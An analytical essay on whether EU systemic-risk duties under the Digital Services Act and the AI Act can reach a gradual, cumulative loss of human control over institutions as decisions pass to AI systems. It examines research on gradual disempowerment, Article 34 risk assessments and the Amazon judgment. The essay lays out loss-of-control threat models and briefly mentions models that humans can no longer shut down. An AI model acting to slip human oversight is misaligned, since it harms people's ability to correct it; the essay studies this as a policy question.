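# Systemic-risk duties for very large platforms and general-purpose AI in EU law

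## The two laws and the question of gradual loss of human control

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union regulations that require a small number of technology companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the harms their products could do to society. The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and places the heaviest duties on the largest. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the systemic-risk duties in both laws itself rather than leaving them to national authorities.

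Some of the harms at stake are sudden, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. Some researchers also worry about a slower harm, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems and collectively lose the ability to steer governments, markets and public debate, even if no system malfunctions. It is unsettled whether the two laws cover this slower harm. That depends partly on how the duties are worded and partly on what the Commission could prove.

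### Who falls under each law

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission both designates these services and enforces the rules against them (Peers, 2026). Article 33 also obliges it to adjust this threshold when the EU's population changes by at least 5% (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Under the law's definitions, a person who only scrolls through what others have posted counts as an active user (Council of the EU, 2022).

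The European Commission's public list, updated on 6 November 2026, shows 25 platforms and three search engines with a designation in force. YouTube reports 416.6 million monthly users, while LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in monthly users. The list also includes shops, pornography sites and Wikipedia. The Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, on 31 August 2026. It can also remove a service, as it did in May 2025 with the adult site Stripchat, whose audience it judged to be below 45 million.

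The AI Act sorts models by capability. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024, an online archive's copy of the law). Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A supercomputer performing a billion billion of these every second would take about 116 days to reach 10^25.

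A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In doing so, it considers criteria that include the model's number of business customers and end users.

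Some things that matter for human control fall outside both laws at this first step. The DSA covers only intermediary services, so it does not cover an office assistant that drafts letters and summarises files but neither publishes its users' content nor searches the web, however many people rely on it. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties bind the developer of a model, not a ministry or bank that hands decisions over to it. Article 2 exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes from the whole AI Act.

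### Duties, supervision and fines

Under the DSA, a designated service must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from its design, functioning and use. Article 34 lists the kinds of systemic risk but does not define the term. According to CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, the company must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, undergo a yearly independent audit, and appoint compliance officers to oversee the work.

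Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Unlike the DSA, the Act does not require a yearly outside audit. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025.

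Under both laws, the company writes the first assessment of the risks and the Commission reviews it. This works well enough for harms that a company can recognise as its own, but less well for harms to which every company contributes a little and which none would list among its own risks.

Under the DSA, the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, for instance when judging whether a company's plan to repair a breach is good enough. Under the AI Act, the Commission's work falls to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency; Article 3(47) treats the two names as interchangeable. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to models that deserve attention.

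Article 74 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €6 billion under the DSA and €3 billion under the AI Act.

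The Commission has other powers besides fines. Once it has established a breach of the DSA's special duties, it should request a detailed action plan from the company and monitor the plan. If the plan fails, the DSA's recitals set out periodic penalty payments and, as a last resort, a procedure to disable access to the service. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also request that the provider mitigate a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that does not comply.

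The DSA entered into force in November 2022, and the Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023 (Lacourt, *DSA*, 2023). Each service has four months to comply after the Commission notifies it, so the first duties began to bind in late August 2023. The rest of the law has applied since 17 February 2024. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers started on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The DSA's duties therefore began about two years before the AI Act's, and by November 2026 the Commission's list included DSA fines against X, Temu and AliExpress.

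### Acute and cumulative harm

An acute harm, such as a factory explosion, has a date, victims and a cause that investigators can trace. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" describes much the same kind of event. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cumulative harm, by contrast, builds up over time or through the small contributions of many actors.

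Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies a similar distinction to existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. On what she calls the decisive view, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, and a superintelligent system is typically responsible. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger, possibly a modest one, causes irreversible collapse. She likens this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate. Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, involves convincing fakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Regulators already discuss each of these as a separate social harm, but she is concerned with the danger they create in combination.

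Kasirzadeh's path still ends in an event, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that may never include one. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, they argue, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this matters more. A government needs its citizens' taxes, as well as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Firms need workers, who then spend what they earn; labour has received roughly 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

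If AI systems take over the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions lose much of their reason to respond to people. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens because they barely tax them. Competition drives the handover, since a firm that keeps humans in every decision falls behind one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Changes in one area then spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. This drift can continue even if every AI system does what its operator asked.

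Suppose a town council decides on building permits, and residents begin to write their objections with an AI assistant because it is quicker and the letters read better. The planning office now receives five times as many letters, so it buys a tool to sort and summarise them. Councillors read the summaries, then ask an assistant which objections have legal weight. Each step is sensible, but ten years later the council still meets and votes without anyone having read an objection or being able to explain the last twenty decisions. Kulveit and colleagues imagine the same thing happening in a state, where politicians formally decide while AI systems advise them on what to legislate, how to draft it and even what the law currently is.

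The council is not disempowered by the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe. Under that standard, people must have lost meaningful influence and, permanently, any realistic means of restoring it, so dependence and temporary delegation do not suffice. This is a reasonable test for the end point, but a duty to prevent a risk has to take effect earlier. The relevant period for legal purposes is therefore the one before the point of no return, when people's joint ability to steer their institutions slowly declines as more decisions pass to AI systems, without any single failure. This decline also differs from "loss of control" in the Code of Practice, which concerns humans who can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, because the council could still switch its assistant off.

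### Why some doubt that it will happen

The main objection is that people would resist a gradual loss of control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both count only the feedback that reinforces the risk and leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict, organised resistance and changes in attitude as the public starts to interpret what is happening to it. He writes that in both scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how past societies have dealt with new technologies.

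This is a serious criticism, but it applies only partly to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports citizens who no longer earn wages, for example, those citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This is one way pushback might fail, but they do not estimate how often it would. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, is more confident. It argues that the remedies are political and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Neither side has data to settle the disagreement, which is about whether those powers remain effective once voters, representatives and regulators all rely on AI systems to tell them what is going on.

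The DSA and the AI Act matter to this dispute because the sceptics count on regulation of this kind to resist a gradual loss of human control. If the two laws can respond to slow, shared harm, they are a working example of that resistance, but if they respond only to incidents, some of it is missing.

### Four questions for every case

A law can miss a slow harm in several ways. Four questions about each legal text and enforcement case distinguish them.

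1. **Does the law name this kind of harm?** The DSA's list of risks includes effects on civic discourse, and the AI Act's definition extends to negative effects on "the society as a whole". Neither phrase mentions human control over institutions. A broad phrase may still cover it, but then the Commission has to argue the point against a company with every reason to contest it.

2. **Does it count harm that builds up slowly and across many actors?** Slowness and the number of actors can come apart. A law might accept ten years of gradual damage by one platform as a systemic risk and still have no way of adding up the small contributions of fifty companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) characterises gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event, so a law that reaches it has to manage both.

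3. **Must the regulator show one company's contribution?** Both laws address companies one at a time, and a fine needs an addressee. In the council example the assistant's developer, the maker of the sorting tool, the planning office and the residents all played a part, and taking any one of them away might have changed very little. Much turns on whether a company breaches its duty by failing to assess a risk properly, which the Commission can establish from the company's own reports, or only by causing some measurable share of the harm.

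4. **What evidence suffices, and what can the regulator order?** Enforcement under the DSA usually passes through preliminary findings, the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law, which the company may contest before any decision. Evidence at that stage concerns a particular service. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of another sort, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, or the proportion of widely consumed content that humans still create. They concede that for many of these systems there is no outside reference point against which to measure the loss. Such figures describe an economy or a culture, and no single company holds them. The same mismatch affects remedies. The Commission can make one platform change its design or one developer withdraw a model, and the planning office can then buy the same service from a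 competitor.

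## Risks to civic discourse and elections under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

Article 34 comes closer than any other part of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) to naming a harm to collective self-government, because it obliges designated services to look for damage to public debate and elections as well as for illegal posts and dangerous goods. They must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that stem from the service's design or functioning, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. The EU's General Court has since interpreted the word "systemic" in a case that Amazon brought. Whether the duty extends to a slow loss of human control depends more on Article 34's list of risks, and on how companies and regulators have interpreted it, than on the meaning of that word.

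### From assessment to audit

Every assessment must cover at least four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, media pluralism and privacy; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, which includes compulsive use. Watolla (2026) notes in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that Meta has added its own category for deceptive and misleading behaviour.

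Article 34 requires a company to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse and elections, including harm that has not happened yet. For physical and mental well-being, the article covers only "serious negative consequences", but it does not limit effects on civic discourse in this way. Read literally, it therefore covers a mild but real effect on public debate, although a company's effort must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk.

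Under Article 34(2), the company must then assess whether and how certain parts of its business influence those risks: its recommender systems (the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees), its content moderation, its terms and conditions and how it enforces them, its advertising systems and its handling of data. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) adds that companies should examine these factors in combination as well as individually. A system can influence a risk without causing it. For example, a video platform's recommender system can affect how many voters hear a rumour about closed polling stations, even if the platform did not start the rumour.

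A company must assess the risks every year, and again before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. Article 35 then requires it to act against the risks it finds, and lists eleven possible measures, including changing the recommender system or the interface, moderating differently, adjusting advertising and labelling synthetic images. The company must pay particular attention to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when choosing measures.

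Each year an outside auditor, paid by the company, gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion. The company then has a month to set out what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. According to the European Commission, the first audits were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, a year after the duties began. The public saw the first reports only that November, and a second batch a year later.

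### What the recitals add

Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Under recital 79, companies should weigh the severity and probability of each risk. To judge severity, they could consider, for example, whether the harm may affect "a large number of persons", its "potential irreversibility", and how difficult it would be to "remedy and restore the situation prevailing prior to the potential impact".

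Speed is not among these criteria. A decline over ten years can rank high on all of them. It may rank higher than a sudden shock, because people who have just lost something usually remember how it worked. The recital uses the word "could", so a company that does not assess irreversibility has not clearly broken the law.

Recital 82, on elections and public debate, mostly repeats the article but adds "democratic processes" to the things at risk. This is the broadest term in this part of the DSA. For example, a town council's procedure for deciding on building permits is a democratic process but would be hard to call civic discourse. The term is harder to rely on, however, because it appears in the recital and not in the article. Recital 84 concerns content and, as CMPF explains, draws attention to lawful material that may do harm as well as illegal material, so a company cannot limit its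 assessment to illegal material.

### Slow harm under the text

Article 34 sets no time limit within which a harm must appear and does not require an incident. Together with the recital on irreversibility, this is the main argument for reading the duty to cover slow harm. Article 36 lends some support, because a separate procedure for emergencies implies that Article 34 is not for emergencies alone. Article 36 applies to crises, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. On the Board's recommendation, the Commission can then order services to examine their part in the threat and act against it, initially for up to three months.

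That argument has limits. Many harms that fall between an emergency and a ten-year decline are still acute. A disinformation campaign in the last week before a vote, for example, can be dated and usually has a culprit whom investigators can at least look for.

The DSA does not define "civic discourse". *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the topics in Article 34 as broad and ambiguous, with room for a huge range of policy issues, but finds a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the key risks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that such subjective categories invite politicisation of the law. "Civic discourse" is vague enough to include harm that develops slowly, but companies can also interpret it as whatever they already measure, such as the fake accounts and false posts they have long counted.

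Public debate and elections let people steer institutions deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues suspected that the institutions' dependence on people matters more. Even on a generous reading, Article 34 does not cover a state's need for its citizens' taxes and labour, or the delegation of decisions inside an institution. In the town council example, residents still debate building permits as freely as before, but no councillor reads what they write.

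Article 34 requires each assessment to be "specific to their services". This prevents a company from submitting a general discussion of democracy, but it also means that no company has to estimate the combined effect of all services. If ten platforms each made political news slightly less visible, each could reasonably and honestly report a minor effect, and someone else would have to assess the total.

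Breaches of Article 34 are easier to prove. The duty is to assess diligently, so a company that omits a foreseeable risk, or covers it in two vague sentences, is in breach whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Commission can establish this from the company's own documents, without working out the company's share of the damage, and can do so separately for each of the ten platforms. The Commission's proceedings against TikTok over the 2024 Romanian presidential election concern duties of this kind. The duty to mitigate is harder to enforce, because a company can reasonably reply that nothing it does alone will be effective against a decline with many contributors. The eleven mitigation options are also limited to the company's own service and conduct, or its cooperation with others. Changing a platform's interface will not help if the planning office comes to rely on a different supplier's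 tool.

Annual assessments can miss gradual change. A feature with a critical impact requires its own assessment, but only the annual assessment can capture the combined effect of many less critical features, and it needs a record of earlier conditions to do so. The test in recital 79 also depends on such a record, since nobody can judge how hard it would be to restore an earlier situation without one. In recital 85, lawmakers hoped that successive assessments would "build on each other" and show how risks evolve, but the binding rule in Article 34(3) only requires companies to keep supporting documents for at least three years. Over a ten-year decline, a company writing its tenth assessment may lawfully have discarded the supporting documents for the first six.

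According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, several American companies changed how they framed hate speech, misinformation and diversity in their 2025 assessments, reflecting political changes in the United States. Readers comparing the 2024 and 2025 reports therefore have to work out whether the risk has changed or only the way companies describe it.

### Guidance for elections, and for the time between them

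Article 35(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks. It issued them for elections in March 2024, before the European Parliament vote that June. The Commission recommends that before a vote, a platform build a team that knows the country and its languages, direct users to official information on how and where to vote, and label political advertising and AI-generated images. The platform should also adjust its recommender system so that falsehoods about the election do not spread widely or earn money. During the campaign, it should have a procedure for handling incidents and a fast way to contact election authorities, fact-checkers and independent groups. Afterwards, it should review what worked and publish a version of the review. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that takes other measures has to show the Commission that they are equally effective.

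Because an election has a polling day, both the company and the Commission can tell whether the work on election risks was done in time.

The Commission does not seem to have issued comparable guidelines for civic discourse between elections, though it has issued them for another risk that isn't tied to particular dates. In July 2025 it adopted guidelines on protecting minors under a different article of the DSA, and it now uses them as a benchmark when it supervises platforms, as the European Board for Digital Services records. The instruments for public debate in an ordinary year are looser. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary set of commitments, has been part of the DSA framework since July 2025, and the large platforms that signed it report twice a year. The Commission is also preparing an incidents and crisis protocol, through which authorities would coordinate when someone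 manipulates information on a large scale or across borders, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

Both concern falsehood and manipulation, so they do little about a decline in civic discourse in which nobody lies, such as people no longer arguing in public because an automated summary of the argument is good enough.

### What companies write in their assessments

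*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, scores the risk reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025. It rates each company from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) on four criteria: whether the company examines its own design as a source of risk, how broadly it understands civic discourse, whether outsiders could check that its measures work, and how open it is about the staff and outside groups involved. No company scored above 3 on any criterion. On whether outsiders could check the measures, Meta scored 1 and the other four scored 2.

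The scores reflect two patterns that Liberties and EPD found across the reports. Companies blame the risk mainly on "bad actors" who misuse an otherwise neutral service, and they treat civic discourse as a matter of protecting elections from disinformation. They pay little attention to slower processes, such as minority voices dropping out or users seeing an ever narrower range of views. The scores are the groups' own judgement, based on a broad view of civic discourse, and a company might fairly answer that the law does not require it to adopt that view. The groups' complaint about missing data is easier to verify, since the published reports contain no baseline figures or measured outcomes. The Commission may know more than the public, because companies can redact confidential material from the published versions.

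X and LinkedIn assess risks to civic discourse differently. In its 2025 assessment, X traces the risks to democratic processes and civic discourse to false or misleading information, voter intimidation or suppression, and "hateful entities". It also goes further than its peers on chilling effects, where people keep quiet for fear of the reaction, and on selective exposure, where they see mostly what they already agree with. These harms are cumulative or nearly so, but according to Liberties and EPD, X mostly treats them as harms to individual users and gives little attention to its own design. Unusually, LinkedIn considers whether its design could make harm worse. It largely concludes that its professional character limits the risk, although politicians and campaigners increasingly use it.

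Watolla, of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, compared how platforms rated risks in their 2024 assessments. Most rate severity and probability to arrive at an "inherent" risk, then subtract the effect of their measures to get a "residual" one. Google uses no numerical scale, while Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five. X and Google consider how far a harm can be remedied, which roughly corresponds to irreversibility in recital 79. Meta considers how many people a harm reaches, what kind of harm it is and who suffers it, and TikTok adds whether it affects individuals or society at large. In Watolla's account, neither lists remediability.

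Omitting reversibility is a serious flaw when assessing a slow loss of control, which is serious mainly because it is hard to reverse. The way some companies estimate probability adds to the problem. TikTok combines likelihood with historical volume, and Google combines it with frequency. These methods suit recurring problems such as counterfeit handbags, where past numbers help predict future ones. A gradual decline produces no count of past cases, so a method that relies on volume will tend to rate it improbable until it is well advanced.

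### The Board's reports

The Board is best placed to combine the companies' separate risk assessments. Article 35(2) requires it to publish a yearly report, in cooperation with the Commission, on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks across the EU and on best practices for mitigating them. The first report came out on 18 November 2025 and the second on 1 July 2026.

On civic discourse, the first report dealt mainly with disinformation, foreign interference, coordinated fake accounts, impersonation and deepfakes. Liberties and EPD criticise it for adopting the companies' own account, in which the harm comes from outsiders. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, quotes the regulators' warning in the report that "over-moderation" by the companies may itself harm civic discourse. He reads this as a tactical reply to critics in the US government who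 call the DSA censorship. He may be right, but the warning is still valid, because a platform that quietly removes lawful political posts over several years narrows public debate as surely as one that promotes lies.

Watolla argues that the Board drew on company reports, audits, academic studies and civil society submissions without showing which source supports which claim. Its chapter on risks follows the order of Article 34 and does not establish which risks are most prominent, where they recur, or how they differ between member states. It also lists mitigation measures without assessing whether they work. Readers cannot detect cumulative harm from a list that does not weigh or compare the risks.

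She also claims that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised and left out foreseeable ones. This looks like a misreading. She relies on the Board's statement that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". In the second report, the Board puts the same sentence after an explanation that a risk of harm differs from harm that has occurred. The Board is describing risks, without claiming that any of them has come true. It therefore still anticipates risks, but does too little with them once it has listed them.

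The second report allows more for gradual harm than the companies' assessments might suggest. The European Board for Digital Services attributes the risks to civic discourse to how companies build and run their services and how large numbers of people use them, rather than to single posts. It notes that some companies and civil-society groups consider these risks most acute around elections but persistent outside them. Some groups told it that disinformation lowers trust in public authorities among minors, who cannot yet vote, so any effect on voting would come years later, if at all. The report's clearest description of cumulative harm is in a separate chapter on gender-based violence, where the Board writes that repeated exposure to harassment may deter people from taking part online. It also cites reports that female politicians receive a disproportionate share of hateful comments and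 that targets of abuse censor themselves or leave.

In the same report, the Board writes that the civic-discourse category is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial, and that tolerating opposing and controversial views is part of civic discourse. This caution is justified because a regulator free to define healthy debate would itself threaten human control. But it applies mainly to mitigation, where a company might suppress lawful speech. Asking a company to examine whether its service is making people less able to follow or influence public decisions does not suppress speech, and the Board's wording does not rule it out.

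The remaining obstacle is a lack of evidence. Liberties and EPD list some metrics that platforms could disclose, such as the variety of sources users see, how strongly the recommender system amplifies civic content, and how often moderators remove posts by mistake. A single company holds or could compute these figures, unlike the economy-wide indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, and the Commission can demand information under Article 67. Article 40 also lets vetted researchers request platform data, and the Board expects its later reports to draw on the results. Scott observes that for the first report, regulators still depended on the companies to flag potential problems. In February 2026, Liberties and EPD asked the Commission to develop core indicators and the Board to set benchmarks. In its report that July, the Board told companies not to read any of it as guidance on complying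 with Articles 34 and 35.

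## How the Amazon judgment defines systemic risk

Article 34 lists kinds of systemic risk without defining the term. Amazon argued that a shop cannot create systemic risk, because a risk is systemic only if there is a system for it to spread through, as there is among banks. The EU's General Court rejected this argument at first instance on 19 November 2025 in *Amazon v Commission*. It held that whether a risk is systemic depends on how much of the population the service could affect. The ruling strengthens the case for reading the duty to cover slow harm, but it does not answer the separate objection that nobody elected Amazon or the Commission to decide what healthy public debate looks like.

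### Amazon's challenge

The Commission designated Amazon's online shop, Amazon Store, on 25 April 2023. Amazon did not dispute its user numbers, since it had reported more than 45 million monthly users that February. It argued instead that Article 33(1), which sets the threshold, was unlawful because it brings large marketplaces under the duties in Articles 34 to 43. Amazon could make this argument because a company that challenges a decision addressed to it can also challenge the general law behind the decision. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) records that Amazon relied on five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: the freedom to conduct a business, property, equal treatment, freedom of expression, and private life, which also protects confidential business information. A German e-commerce association, bevh, supported Amazon, while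 the European Parliament, the Council and the consumer organisation BEUC supported the Commission.

Amazon's comparison with banks had some basis. Financial regulators typically call a risk systemic when the failure of one institution can bring down others. Suppose a bank has €5 billion of its own capital and has lent €6 billion to a second bank. If the second bank collapses and repays nothing, the first becomes insolvent too, even if it was otherwise well run. Its own lenders then face the same problem, and banks that hold similar assets lose money when the failing banks sell theirs in a hurry. Because the damage spreads through these links, a big bank without them could fail and hurt many customers without bringing down other banks.

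Amazon argued that marketplaces have no such links, because one shop's failure does not cause another's. It said the same of social networks, content-sharing services and search engines, an argument that would have undermined the DSA's whole chapter on systemic risk, not just its application to marketplaces. It also argued that advertisements and customer comments on marketplaces mainly concern products, so marketplaces pose little threat to democratic processes, public health or privacy.

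### Reach in place of contagion

In a single paragraph on the argument about systems, the court held that the DSA is meant to reduce risks to "society as a whole" that could affect "a significant part of the population" of the EU, not the risks that platforms pose as parts of a system. Marketplaces can therefore cause systemic risks even though they are independent of one another. The court based this on recital 76, under which the risks of a platform that reaches about a tenth of the population may have a disproportionate impact.

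The General Court of the European Union noted that sellers and customers could use advertisements or comments to spread political campaigns, religious advocacy and discriminatory material, and it cited Amazon's own advertising terms, which prohibited such content. Amazon also accepted that illegal products could appear on marketplaces. The court reasoned that even if Amazon's checks had worked until then, its store could still expose a large number of people to illegal content in future for as long as it had 45 million users.

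The same court had ruled against Zalando, a German fashion retailer, eleven weeks earlier. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods through a "Partner Programme", and only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated from the value of the sales that this part had about 30 million users, but the Commission counted all of the company's more than 83 million users. The court accepted the higher figure because Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' information (*The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, press release, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

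Reach here means exposure, so a person who only reads the name of a third-party product or looks at its photograph counts. A company without the data to prove that its reach is smaller bears the consequences. This rule is convenient for a regulator, but it doesn't measure whether anything harmed those users. Zalando replied that its "highly curated business model" poses no systemic risk (Reuters, *Zalando to appeal EU court ruling rejecting its challenge*, 2025). Careful curation could well lower the risk that Zalando reports in its yearly assessment, but on the reasoning in *Amazon*, Zalando must still make that assessment.

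Both rulings have been appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Its six grounds include claims that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Tar (2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February 2026, in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. An appeal can raise only points of law. The meaning of "systemic" is a point of law, so the Court of Justice could adopt a different definition if Amazon pursues it.

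### What is left of the comparison with finance

Some academic lawyers still find financial law a useful guide to the DSA. Stanescu's *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (2026), a post on the blog EU Law Analysis, defends his earlier working paper against the DSA Observatory, a research project that follows the law. The Observatory had read the judgment as a break with financial thinking about systemic risk. Stanescu replies that the court rejected only Amazon's particular use of the comparison. He concedes that links between companies are no longer a necessary part of the definition. In his view, the DSA still shares a style of supervision with financial law: it singles out some companies because of their size, makes them act before harm occurs, and leaves the legislature wide discretion when a court reviews the rules. He calls this style "macroprudential", a term for supervision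 that aims at the stability of the whole financial system, whereas "microprudential" supervision aims at the soundness of each bank.

Stanescu is right about what the court decided, since in that paragraph it answers one argument and makes no general statement about financial law. It is less clear how much the remaining comparison with macroprudential regulation explains, because many preventive laws would look macroprudential by the features he lists. EU rules on chemical plants, for example, also put heavier duties on sites that hold larger amounts of dangerous material, and require safety reports before any accident.

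His list omits the feature of financial supervision that would help most with slow harm, which is monitoring the total amount of lending. Macroprudential supervisors do this because a credit boom can become dangerous over several years while each bank's own books look sound. Financial law therefore offers a way to think about cumulative harm that no single firm would report. The DSA's nearest equivalent is the Board's yearly report, which so far lists risks without weighing them.

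Stanescu also notes that the court did not expressly decide whether Article 34's list of risks is exhaustive. The DSA Observatory infers from some passages that it is. He thinks the court may have been referring only to the risks relevant to the case, which seems the safer reading, particularly as the article says that systemic risks "include" those on the list. The question matters a great deal for gradual loss of human control, which the list does not mention. If the list is closed, the Commission has to bring the harm under civic discourse, elections or a fundamental right. If it is open, the Commission can argue for a new category, but the company will answer that it could not have known it had to assess that category.

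### Slow harm under each meaning

A definition based on contagion requires an initial failure and a route by which it spreads. In the town council example, nothing fails. The residents' assistant writes good letters, the sorting tool sorts them and the council meets on schedule. Kulveit and colleagues do describe a kind of spread, in which changes in the economy alter what states and cultures respond to, but this is a shift in incentives, not a chain of failures. A regulator bound by the banking definition would have to find a triggering event, and there may not be one.

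The court's definition requires neither a failure nor a chain reaction, and it sets no time limit. A design that slightly weakened 100 million people's grasp of public affairs over ten years would qualify as readily as a dangerous toy on sale to the same number tomorrow. (The AI Act's recital 110 does mention a "chain reaction", so the reasoning in *Amazon* does not transfer to that law automatically.)

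In *Amazon*, the court moved quickly from exposure to risk, reasoning that a marketplace may expose a significant part of the EU to illegal content and "consequently" may create a systemic risk. This reasoning works for dangerous toys, because offering them for sale is already a large part of the problem. It works less well when exposure is universal and mostly harmless. A service's reach determines whether its provider must assess negative effects under Article 34, but it doesn't show that there are any. For example, knowing that 100 million people use a service doesn't tell us whether they are losing influence over their institutions.

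The judgment's definition also leaves out harm on a smaller scale. Amazon complained that a platform confined to one member state escapes the strictest duties even if a large share of that country uses it, although some risks, such as those to the democratic process, are national. The General Court of the European Union answered that there is also a democratic process at EU level, and that platforms in one country are less likely to create EU-wide risks. This adequately answers Amazon, but a service used by every adult in Denmark, which has about six million people, would fall well short of the threshold, and people exercise much of their collective control through national parliaments and town councils.

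Harm spread across many actors also remains a problem. Since platforms need not form a system, the Commission can act against one without proving any link to the others. For the same reason, the judgment gives it no method for adding up small contributions. Fifty services with ten million users each could together reach most of the EU, and the Commission could designate none of them. A definition based on links between firms would have been much worse for slow harm, but it would at least have required someone to study the links.

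### How closely the court looked

The court accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, because they may be expensive, disrupt its organisation and require complex technical work. It then asked only whether the legislature's choice was "manifestly inappropriate". EU courts apply this lenient test when lawmakers make political, economic and social choices that involve complex assessments. Under it, a law is not invalid merely because a less restrictive one was available.

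Amazon argued that lawmakers could have left marketplaces out, judged each platform on qualitative criteria, or used a rebuttable presumption as in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition in digital markets. The court replied that case-by-case criteria would take longer and cost the Commission more, and that none of the alternatives would work as well. It gave little weight to Amazon's expenses because neither Amazon nor bevh had estimated the cost of the changes to IT systems, and because consumer protection can justify even substantial losses for some firms.

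The General Court of the European Union gave closer scrutiny to duties involving confidential information, asking whether the interference was limited to what was strictly necessary. Article 39 of the DSA requires designated services to publish a searchable archive of their advertisements, and Article 40 gives researchers access to data. Both provisions passed this test. Amazon said that advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, and the archive does not reveal how successful an advertisement was. Researchers have to show that they can keep the data they receive confidential. The ruling on Article 40 is important for slow harm, because a record of how a service has affected people over the years would probably have to come from this kind of access.

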